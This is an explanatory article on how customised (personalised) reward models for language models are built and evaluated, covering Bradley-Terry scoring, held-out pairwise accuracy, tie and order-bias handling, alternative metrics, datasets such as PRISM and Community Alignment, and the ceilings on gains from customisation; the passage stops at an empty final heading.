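# Evaluating Customised Reward Models: Accuracy on Held-Out Preference Pairs and the Baselines It Must Be Compared With

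## What is a reward model, and how is it customised to a user?

A reward model is a machine-learning model used in place of human judgement of text. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher when a person is more likely to favour the response. Some reward models instead compare two responses and pick the better one. Developers of large language models rely on reward models because training requires far more judgements than people could supply.

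A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one a person preferred. For example, someone asks a chatbot how vaccines work, gets one response of six paragraphs and one of two sentences, and picks the short one. A preference dataset holds thousands of these pairs, usually from many people.

Engineers usually train one shared reward model on everyone's preference pairs, so its scores don't depend on who is judging. Papers also call this model "global" or "vanilla". If half the users prefer six paragraphs and half prefer two sentences, the shared model can't match both preferences. A customised reward model (many papers say "personalised") receives some information about the user, the group or the domain, and its scores change accordingly. Researchers have proposed many designs since 2023, and they mostly support them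 by reporting the share of unseen pairs that the model ranks as the user did. That share can rise because the model has learned something about the user or simply because it has trained on more pairs from the same dataset, and we can't tell which from the share alone.

### From preference pairs to scores

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into two phases. First, engineers fit a reward model to people's choices. Then they use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, the language model that writes the responses, so that its responses receive higher scores from the reward model.

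A reward model can also steer a policy's outputs without retraining the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The link between scores and choices is nearly always a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

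P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the model gives the long vaccine response (A) a score of 2.1 and the short one (B) a score of 0.9. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts a 77% chance that a person picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person picked. If the person picked A, the loss is −ln(0.77), about 0.26. If the person picked B, it is −ln(0.23), about 1.46, and the next update lowers r(A) and raises r(B). The model learns its scores through many small updates like this over all the pairs.

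The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 77%. We therefore cannot infer the absolute level of a person's scores from their choices. Poddar and colleagues warn that models fitted to different users can end up on very different scales, which makes it harder to train one policy on all of them.

The formula also has a single score per response, so a shared model can only treat disagreement between users as noise. If 77 people in 100 prefer the longer of two responses, a model that predicts 77% matches the population but always picks the wrong response for the other 23. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which one user wants a formal response, another wants a casual one, and the shared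 model learns nearly equal scores for both, which serves neither user.

### Scalar and generative reward models

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which give each response a single number. A generative reward model is a language model that takes the prompt and two responses as text and writes which response is better, sometimes with reasons. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists both forms and notes that most existing methods for customised preferences use scalar scores.

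Scalar scores put any number of responses in one consistent order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. A generative model compares two responses at a time, which doesn't guarantee a consistent order, and its choice may even change when the two are swapped in the input. But an engineer can customise it by editing a sentence in its prompt. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built such a judge with the language model GPT-4o. They gave it two responses and a value, such as "traditional" rather than "secular-rational", and it selected the response closer to that value. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand, it matched their labels 85.8% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78.3% for self-expression versus survival values.

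### What a model can be customised to

*Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes alignment to a single user, the narrowest target, from alignment to a persona (a type of user) or to everyone.

An intermediate option is to customise a reward model to a group of users. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with two user bases. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one base wants an answer that affirms its faith and the other wants a secular one. Choosing the right reward model for a user requires knowing only which base they belong to. The weakness of this approach is that preferences vary within a group. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object in *LoRe* that sorting people by demographics or personality fails when their preferences do not match the categories.

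A reward model can also be customised to a domain. For example, a firm that runs a legal help desk might train one on lawyers' choices without recording which lawyer made which choice. This kind of customisation is hard to distinguish from ordinary training on the firm's data.

Finally, the target can be a written criterion that the user has declared, so nobody has to infer what the user wants. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used six criteria in three opposed pairs. A response should suit an elementary school pupil or only a PhD student in the field, be concise or include all the background, and be friendly or unfriendly. Picking one criterion from each pair gives eight possible users.

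### How information about the user enters the model

The most direct design is a separate reward model for each user, trained only on that user's pairs. Dong and colleagues point out that this would in theory be the best possible design if each user supplied enough pairs. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) put the usual requirement at thousands of data points per user, but the median participant in PRISM, one of the main human datasets, supplied 19 comparisons. All the other designs make up for this shortage by using other people's pairs as well.

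One can train a single model on everyone's preferences and give it an input that identifies the user. The crudest version puts a user label in front of the prompt. A more flexible version learns an embedding for each user, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, train a small user model of this kind jointly with the policy. It accepts either users' written descriptions of their preferences or their past choices. In the reward-model form that Dong and colleagues tested, the loss has two parts, one computed with the user's own embedding and one with a generic user's. The second part keeps the model useful for preferences that people share.

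A weighted sum separates the shared and personal parts of the model more fully. The model learns a small set of reward functions that all users share, and each user has a short list of weights that set how much each function counts. LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) both work this way. Customising the model to a new user then requires only a few weights. PReF estimates them from 10 to 20 questions, each time choosing the pair of responses for which the current estimate of the weights is least certain.

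Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) skips the fitting step for new users. A second network, the encoder, takes a few of the user's preference pairs and outputs a probability distribution over a latent variable, a hidden list of numbers representing what makes this user's choices differ from other people's. The reward model then scores responses using a sample from that distribution. The spread of the distribution can also show how uncertain the estimate is. VPL needs no user profile, only several pairs known to come from the same person.

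*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) builds on an older idea from psychology, the ideal point. Each person has a favourite spot in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response lies nearer to it. PAL learns a few prototype ideal points and places each user at a weighted average of them. As a simplified example, suppose responses differ only in length and the prototypes are at 50 and 400 words. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has an ideal point of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 400 = 120 words. This user prefers 100 words to 300, but also 100 words to 10. A reward that always rose as responses got shorter could not represent the second preference. This approach is not entirely separate from weighted sums, since Bose and colleagues show that the second version of PAL, where the ideal point depends on the prompt, is a special case of their own formula.

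The last way to customise a reward model is through its prompt. Dong and colleagues retrieve the three examples from a user's history that most resemble the new query, include them in a language model's prompt, and ask it to predict the user's choice. The prompt can also include a persona (a description such as age and profession) or a written criterion. This works for scalar models too. Jang and colleagues trained one reward model that took the criterion as part of its input, and found that it worked better for training the policy than a separate model for each criterion. They suspect that scores from separate models were hard to put on a common scale, as one would expect from the Bradley-Terry formula.

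These designs can be combined. For example, Lee and colleagues use an encoder to infer a distribution for each user, as VPL does, and then turn it into weights on shared reward functions, as in LoRe.

### Two users who disagree, in numbers

The weighted sum has a compact form, which Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write as

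r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)·V·w_u.

Here x is the prompt, y the response and u the user. The embedding e(x,y) is a list of numbers (4,096 in the experiments) that an existing reward model computes for the prompt and response together. V is a table with one column for each shared reward direction. Only the weights w_u are specific to the user.

Take an embedding with three entries and two directions. The long vaccine response A has the embedding (2, 0, 1) and the short response B has (0, 1, 1). The first column of V is (1, 0, 0.5), which one might call "detail", and the second is (0, 2, 0.5), "brevity". Multiplying each embedding by the two columns gives A the pair of scores (2.5, 0.5) and B the pair (0.5, 2.5). Everyone shares these four numbers. Now let Ana put most of her weight on detail and Ben most of his on brevity:

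| | Weights (detail, brevity) | Score of A | Score of B | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.8, 0.2) | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Ben | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.23 |
| Average of the two | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

For Ana, the score of A is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1. The bottom row shows that a model shared by these two people would give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. The third entry of the embedding is the same for both responses. It adds 0.5 to every score and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This entry might represent accuracy, which doesn't affect the choice between two equally accurate responses.

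Eldagla and colleagues further split the weights into a part shared by the population and a personal deviation. In the example, the shared part is (0.5, 0.5), Ana's deviation is (+0.3, −0.3) and Ben's is (−0.3, +0.3). Setting every deviation to zero leaves a shared reward model. Comparing the customised model with a shared model trained on the same pairs shows whether the personal part improves accuracy.

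Whether weights can be negative affects which disagreements the formula can express. LoRe requires weights that are never negative and that add up to one. With the "detail" column alone, Ana and Ben would both get a weight of 1, and the model would predict an 88% chance of A for each of them. PReF and the method of Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so the same column can give Ana a weight of +0.6 and Ben −0.6, which predicts a 77% chance of A for Ana and 23% for Ben, as before. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on 60 artificial users whose preferences they had set. With one direction, LoRe ranked 50.9% of the test pairs correctly, about as good as guessing, while their version, which allows negative weights, ranked 89.0% correctly. With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8%.

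The example gives the columns of V labels like "detail" for convenience, but a fitted column has no fixed meaning on its own. If we mix the columns together and adjust the weights to compensate, every score stays the same, so only the combined direction V·w_u describes a user.

### Training, validation and test pairs; seen and unseen users

Researchers divide a preference dataset into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model on the training set and use the validation set to choose settings, such as the number of shared directions or when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end. The test pairs are the held-out pairs on which papers report accuracy. If a team chooses settings using the test set, the reported accuracy tends to be higher than the model's accuracy on new pairs.

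How the pairs are split into training and test sets also matters. When a person picks one response out of four, that choice yields three pairs, all containing the winning response. If two of these pairs go into the training set and the third into the test set, the model is tested on a response it was trained on. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by holding out whole conversation turns, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

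With customised models there is a second division, between people. Chen and colleagues distinguish seen accuracy, measured on new pairs from users whose other pairs were in the training set, from unseen accuracy, measured on users who were absent from it. An unseen user still has to supply something. Bose and colleagues use four sets of pairs:

1. training pairs from seen users, which fix the shared directions and the seen users' weights;
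2. test pairs from the same users;
3. a few pairs from each unseen user, which set that user's weights while the shared directions stay frozen;
4. test pairs from the unseen users.

On the summarisation dataset Reddit TL;DR, for instance, they used 20 seen and 20 unseen annotators, with 100 or 150 training pairs for each seen annotator and 50 for each unseen one. Encoder-based methods keep the same division but replace the fitting in the third step with one pass through the encoder. A user who has supplied no pairs can only get an average, and Chen and colleagues suggest the average of the seen users' weights.

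Testing on unseen users is closer to deployment, where new users arrive with almost no history. Accuracy can also differ between seen and unseen users, because a model with many parameters per user may memorise the seen users' pairs and learn little that applies to anyone else.

### Five datasets

Much of the evidence on customised reward models comes from five datasets, three with human judges and two with simulated ones.

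Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to hold conversations, many about values or controversial subjects, with 21 language models. In the first turn, each participant saw up to four responses and rated each on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Researchers have to derive preference pairs from these scores. For example, ratings of 80, 65, 40 and 40 give five pairs and one tie, which researchers must drop or break. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same responses.

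Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose one of four responses to each prompt. To make the four differ, the researchers asked a model to write them together so that they "represent diverse values", instead of sampling them independently, as is usual. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so users' choices can be compared directly. Eldagla and colleagues say the dataset has 15,000 participants, but that figure comes from a separate survey in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

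In the Reddit TL;DR dataset, human workers compared two summaries of a Reddit post, and the records include each worker's identifier. A few workers made most of the comparisons, so this dataset has the most pairs per person and the fewest people.

P-SOUPS refers to the data of Jang and colleagues. GPT-4 judged responses to 10,000 prompts, with one of the six written criteria in its own prompt.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them all with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a random set of weights on those ten scores, so any number of users can be generated. A single setting controls how much they differ, from each user nearly copying one of the ten models to all users resembling the average. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users behave like people. Results on PersonalLLM also call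 for caution because LoRe and PReF assume exactly this kind of user, a weighted sum of fixed reward functions. Success shows that such a method can recover this structure when it is present, but not whether human preferences have it.

Papers often use only part of a dataset, so the counts below vary with the version.

| Dataset | Who judged | Users | Size | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Online crowdworkers | 1,500 | 68,371 scored responses in 27,172 sets | Human |
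| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | 3,603 | 233,319 choices, each among four responses | Human |
| Reddit TL;DR | Workers comparing summaries | 40 in the version of Bose and colleagues; 5 in that of Dong and colleagues | About 4,000 pairs per worker in the first version; the second paper lists 179,000 samples | Human |
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4 with a written criterion | 6 criteria, which combine into 8 users | 53,000 pairs as Dong and colleagues count them | Simulated |
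| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixes of 10 reward models | Unlimited; 8 in the version of Dong and colleagues | 10,402 prompts with 8 responses each, or 28 possible pairs per prompt | Simulated |

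## How is accuracy on held-out preference pairs computed?

To compute pairwise accuracy, researchers run a reward model on every held-out pair and count how often it gives the higher score to the response that the person preferred. For n pairs,

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[r_u(x_i, y_i⁺) > r_u(x_i, y_i⁻)].

Here x_i is the prompt of pair i, y_i⁺ is the response that user u preferred, and y_i⁻ is the other one. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For a shared reward model, the formula is the same without the subscript u. If a generative model gives no scores, the term equals 1 when the model picks the preferred response. Picking at random gives 50% accuracy on average.

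Take five held-out pairs from one user. The probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Pair | Score of preferred response | Score of other response | Difference | Probability given to the user's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | +1.2 | 0.77 | Right |
| 2 | 3.0 | −1.0 | +4.0 | 0.98 | Right |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.52 | Right |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.35 | Wrong |
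| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Tie |

The inequality holds for three pairs out of five, so the accuracy is 60%. Pairs 2 and 3 count the same, although the two responses' scores are far apart in one pair and nearly equal in the other.

### Ties

Pair 5 is a tie, so the strict inequality counts it as an error. Giving half a point for the tie would raise the accuracy in the table to 70%, and dropping the pair would raise it to 75%. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, also use the strict inequality, on a benchmark where one response in each pair meets a user's own criteria and the other violates them.

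Exact ties are rare for scalar models, whose scores have many decimal places, but common when a generative model gives ratings. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to rate responses from 1 to 10 and found that several responses to a prompt often got the same rating. It gave half a point when the correct response tied for the top with one other, a third when it tied with two, and a quarter when it tied with three. Under this rule, a model that rates everything 5 gets the same result as guessing, whereas the strict rule would give it zero. Dropping ties is harder to defend, because a model that ties on the difficult pairs is not scored on them, and two models are then compared on different sets of pairs.

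People can also have no preference between two responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) took its pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between responses from two unnamed language models, and excluded every vote for "tie". This is fair to the reward models, since they are all scored on the same pairs, but the accuracy then covers only comparisons where the visitor had a preference.

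### Order effects in generative models

The order of the two responses doesn't affect a scalar model, but it can change a generative model's choice. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three language models on 1,120 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

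If a dataset always lists the preferred response first, a model that always picks the first response gets 100%. Shuffling the responses lowers this to 50%, and Ma and colleagues shuffle for this reason. But shuffling makes the result random on every pair where the model chooses by position. The alternative is to run each pair in both orders, which doubles the computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if the model prefers the same response in both orders and recording a tie otherwise.

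The rule for ties can greatly affect the reported accuracy. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the preferred response both times on 60 pairs, picks the other response both times on 10, and changes its choice with the order on 30, which are counted as ties. Giving half a point per tie yields 75%, the same as randomising the response order would give on average. Counting ties as errors yields 60%, and dropping them yields 86%.

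Running both orders also shows how much of a verdict comes from the slot. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) puts verdicts on a scale from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). If v_fwd is the verdict with a given response in slot A and v_rev the verdict with it in slot B, then

preference for the response = (v_fwd − v_rev)/2 and slot bias = (v_fwd + v_rev)/2.

A verdict of +2 before the swap and +1 after it gives a preference of 0.5 and a slot bias of 1.5, so most of the +2 came from the response's position. The calculation assumes equal steps between verdicts. Of the three judges in the experiment, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had a small bias towards the second slot, while a bias towards the first slot dominated Nemotron's verdicts.

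Researchers can't look up a model's order bias and correct for it, because its direction changes between tests. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had 329 order-dependent results on a dataset of summaries, and in 273 of them it picked the second slot both times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the opposite for the same model, with the first response winning in 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, but *DIAL* (2026) also cites earlier work in which sensitivity to order varied with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. When researchers test whether adding a user's profile to the prompt helps, they should therefore present the responses in the same orders with and without the profile. Otherwise a gain of a few points could come from the change in order rather than the profile.

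### Filtering out weak preferences

Researchers can also raise accuracy by removing pairs from the test. On PRISM's slider, a participant who rates two responses 81 and 79 has barely expressed a preference, so a team might keep only pairs at least 20 points apart. Suppose a model ranks 80% of these pairs correctly but only 56% of the closer ones, and the two groups are the same size. Its accuracy is 68% on all pairs and 80% after filtering. Both figures are legitimate, but we can't compare one paper's filtered accuracy with another's unfiltered accuracy.

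Filtering preference pairs by agreement between judges would also remove much of the advantage a customised reward model might have over a shared one. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to label responses as accurate or inaccurate. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which response was the most accurate, and discarded the roughly 30% of items where the two models' judgements differed. This is reasonable for facts, but the same filter on preferences would remove the pairs on which users disagree, and these are the pairs where knowing the user can help.

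### One preferred response against several others

The original *RewardBench* (2024) compared one chosen response with one rejected response, so random guessing would score 50%. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased requests that people sent to chatbots. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. A model gets credit only if it scores the correct response above all three others, so random guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format to leave more room between strong models' scores and the score from guessing.

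Existing reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. The prompts are harder, but the best-of-four format alone can also lower a score, because a model fails a prompt if it gets any of the three comparisons wrong. Suppose a model ranks 80% of the individual comparisons correctly, so that it makes an average of 0.6 errors per prompt. It fails 20% of the prompts if every failed prompt has three errors, and 60% if no prompt has more than one. Its best-of-four accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

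Using more responses doesn't always change the chance level. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also reports results on a benchmark with three chosen and three rejected responses per prompt. It averages over all nine pairings of a chosen response with a rejected one, so chance stays at 50%.

The sixth domain of RewardBench 2, Ties, covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The score depends partly on whether every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the model passes both parts. If "red" scored 6.0 instead, the spread would be 3.4, and the model would fail the second part for favouring one right answer too strongly.

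The table shows the six domains and the scores of two models, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

| Domain | Prompts | What distinguishes the correct response | Gemini | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 61.9 | 50.0 |
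| Maths | 183 | Right answer | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines where a written rubric requires it | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | 81.1 | 72.9 |
| Average over domains | | | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| Average over prompts | | | 80.4 | 84.4 |

Malik and colleagues rank models by the average over domains, which puts Gemini ahead. In this average, a Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as a Focus prompt. Weighting every prompt equally, as in the bottom row, puts Skywork ahead by four points.

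RewardBench 2 does not link its labels to individual users. Malik and colleagues built it around correctness, partly to avoid the subjectivity of human preferences, so a high score does not show how well a model follows one person's taste.

### Averaging over pairs or over users

Testing customised models involves the same kind of choice, this time between averaging accuracy over pairs and averaging it over users. Suppose Ana supplied 90 held-out pairs and Ben supplied 10.

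| | Ana (90 pairs) | Ben (10 pairs) | Average over pairs | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 80% | 40% | 76% | 60% |
| Customised model | 70% | 80% | 71% | 75% |

The shared model ranks 72 of Ana's 90 pairs and 4 of Ben's 10 correctly, or 76 out of 100. The customised model ranks 63 and 8 correctly, or 71 out of 100. Customisation therefore lowers accuracy by 5 points when averaged over pairs but raises it by 15 points when averaged over users.

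The average over pairs gives Ana nine times Ben's weight. If the training data had the same proportions, the shared model's training loss weighted the two users the same way, so the average over pairs tests that model on the mixture it was fitted to. The average over users is a closer match for the claim that customisation serves users better. But Ben's 80% has a wide margin of error because it comes from ten pairs, and a single pair moves it by 10 points. With a dataset as uneven as Reddit TL;DR, a paper should give both averages.

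### What accuracy discards

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it ignores the size of the difference. For example, two models that each rank 80 of 100 pairs correctly both have 80% accuracy, even if one always assigns a probability of 0.80 to the response it scores higher and the other always assigns 0.99.

Log loss tells them apart. It is the training loss from the Bradley-Terry model, averaged over held-out pairs:

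log loss = (1/n) · Σ ln(1 + e^(r_u(x_i, y_i⁻) − r_u(x_i, y_i⁺))).

| | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model that gives its pick 0.80 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Model that gives its pick 0.99 | 80% | 0.93 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.69 |

The model with probabilities of 0.80 is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the person makes that choice. The other model is overconfident. Each of its 20 errors adds −ln(0.01), about 4.6, to its total loss, which raises its average log loss above that of a coin flip. Yet the two models could differ only in scale, because multiplying every score of the calibrated model by about 3.3 turns 0.80 into 0.99. Engineers can correct the scale with a single multiplier fitted on the validation set, and should do so before they draw strong conclusions from a difference in log loss.

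Log loss can also measure an effect of customisation that accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a shared model gives the longer response a probability of 0.77 on every prompt, but Ben picks the longer one only 55% of the time. A customised model that lowers the probability to 0.55 matches how often Ben picks the longer response. Both models still pick the longer response every time, so both have an accuracy of 55% and the customisation gain is zero, but the log loss falls from 0.81 to 0.69.

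Log loss requires probabilities, but a generative model that only names the better response doesn't output any. A few confident errors can also dominate log loss. AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, isn't dominated by such errors and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. To apply it to preferences, one can list every pair in both orders and record the first response's score minus the second's. The AUC is then the probability that a random entry whose first response the user preferred has a larger difference than a random entry whose second response the user preferred. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

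For example, two models each rank three of four pairs correctly, with differences of 2, 3 and 4 in favour of the user's choice. On the fourth pair, the first model is wrong by 0.5 and the second by 5. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but the first has an AUC of 0.94 and the second 0.56. AUC is therefore more informative than accuracy about whether a model's errors fall on the pairs where it was least certain.

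Shenfeld and colleagues used AUC-ROC to test how well PReF's learned rewards predict a user's choices, separately from the quality of the responses a policy produces with those rewards. They describe the figures in their table comparing PReF with VPL and PAL as AUC-ROC in the text, but as win rates in the caption. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge favours the customised response. Under either description, PReF's 85% after 20 answers from a user is not an accuracy. Pooling users in an AUC compares one user's score differences with another's, which may be on different scales. Computing the AUC for each user and then averaging avoids this.

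None of these measures shows why a model favoured a response. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, object that pairwise tests reduce evaluation to a binary decision and hide which kinds of preference a model has learned. They freeze a reward model and train small classifiers on its internal representation of a response to predict six properties, including harmlessness, helpfulness and verbosity. In the easier version of their test, the classifiers for the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B were right 90.9% of the time on harmlessness and 71.1% on helpfulness. A successful classifier shows that the representation contains information about a property, but the model's score need not depend on that information.

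### Several metrics together: Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to test reward models on 12 metrics. Seven use 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on responses from 20 language models. The other five use 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following, where a program can check each answer. Each of these prompts has 32 responses from the same language model, so the reward model must distinguish between responses written in a similar style. The researchers discarded most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

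| Data | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | Accuracy | Share of votes predicted correctly, without ties |
| Human votes | Spearman and Kendall correlations (two metrics) | Match between the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models and the human ranking |
| Human votes | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Match with the rates at which each language model beats the others |
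| Human votes | Separability, confidence agreement and Brier score (three metrics) | Whether the reward model separates the language models clearly, and whether its confidence is justified |
| Checked answers | Accuracy | Share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks above the incorrect one |
| Checked answers | AUC-ROC | How well scores separate correct from incorrect responses |
| Checked answers | Maximum score, end score and error in best-of-K selection (three metrics) | How often the reward model's top choice among K responses is correct, for K from 1 to 32 |

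The best-of-K metrics can reveal a weakness that pairwise accuracy does not. As K grows, the set is more likely to contain a correct response, but also more likely to contain a bad response that the reward model scores very highly. An end score at K = 32 below the maximum suggests that the reward model is selecting such bad responses.

Frick and colleagues report PPE's metrics separately and by type of prompt, then check which ones predict people's votes on language models trained with the reward models. Two models with similar accuracy can differ widely on the other metrics. On PPE's human preference data, the reward model Starling-RM-34B had an accuracy of 62.9%, and Gemini-1.5-Pro-001, prompted as a judge, had 62.6%. But the Spearman correlation with the human ranking of language models was 0.81 for Starling and 0.94 for Gemini. A likely reason is that Gemini's errors were spread across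 the 20 language models and mostly cancelled out, while Starling's tended to favour some of them. The Brier score, a mean squared error of predicted probabilities where lower is better, was 0.15 for Starling and 0.07 for Gemini. PPE computes it on predictions of which language model ranks higher, so it doesn't measure calibration on individual preference pairs.

The votes in PPE come from 6,120 people, who cast fewer than three each on average. This is enough to test a shared reward model, but there is almost no data per user for fitting a customised one or computing an accuracy for each user.

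## How high can accuracy go, and how much of it can customisation add?

An accuracy of 70% is poor if every pair contrasts a right answer with a wrong one, because a perfect model would score 100%. It may be close to the limit if people disagree about most of the pairs. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), participants who compared the same pairs of screen designs agreed only 62.4% of the time. To interpret an accuracy, we need to know the best possible score with no information about the user and the best possible score with perfect information. The difference between these two scores is the most that customisation can add.

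### What people and reward models score

Some well-known early figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of the training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The researchers also divided labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers in the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy. The arithmetic below shows that a reward model with 72.4% accuracy has not necessarily reached the limit set by labellers who agree 72.6% of the time.

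More recent accuracies on human choices mostly fall between 57% and 80%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists results for many models on PPE's Chatbot Arena votes and on the original RewardBench, where most pairs contrast a good response with a flawed one.

| Model | PPE human votes | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.2% | 89.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 64.2% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7% | 86.7% |
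| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 93.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 79.8% | 97.8% |

Every model scores much lower on the human votes. But a user-blind model later reached almost 80% on these votes (last row), so 64% was not the limit, assuming the public preference pairs it trained on included no test votes.

Accuracy also varies by subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested a proprietary and a public reward model on human votes, excluding ties. The proprietary model ranked 87.5% of 120 maths pairs correctly, but 73.9% of 195 coding pairs. The public model scored 70.8% on maths and 57.3% on coding.

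### The user-blind ceiling and the noise ceiling

Suppose a share p of users prefers response A to response B. A user-blind predictor gives the same answer for every user, so its accuracy on that pair is at most max(p, 1 − p), which it reaches by choosing the majority's preference. If 60% of users prefer A, its maximum accuracy is 60%. A model that predicts every user's preference correctly would score 100%.

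Now consider a dataset in which users are unanimous on 70% of the pairs and split 60/40 on the other 30%. The best user-blind accuracy is

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 60% = 88%,

so customisation can add at most 12 points.

This assumes that every label records the user's real preference. But people sometimes misread responses, click the wrong button or choose almost at random when they don't care. Suppose each label flips with probability e, independently of everything else. Even a perfect user-aware model then scores only 1 − e, called the noise ceiling, because it cannot predict the flips.

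Flips also lower the user-blind ceiling. With e = 10%, a predictor that sides with the majority scores 90% on the unanimous pairs. On the split pairs, it scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, the share of recorded labels that favour A. The user-blind ceiling is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 58% = 80.4%, while the user-aware ceiling is 90%. Customisation can therefore add at most 9.6 points, down from 12 without flips.

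In general, the room on a single pair is

(1 − 2e) · min(p, 1 − p).

The second factor is the share of users in the minority. The first factor shrinks as labels become noisier, which reduces how much accuracy customisation can add. At e = 50% the labels are random, so customisation can't add any.

The ceilings come from noise in the test labels. Noise in the training labels often lowers accuracy less, because random flips average out over many pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped 10% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset before training reward models, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. A customised model has fewer pairs from each user to average over. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, so about two would be wrong if 10% were flipped.

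### Why agreement is not the ceiling

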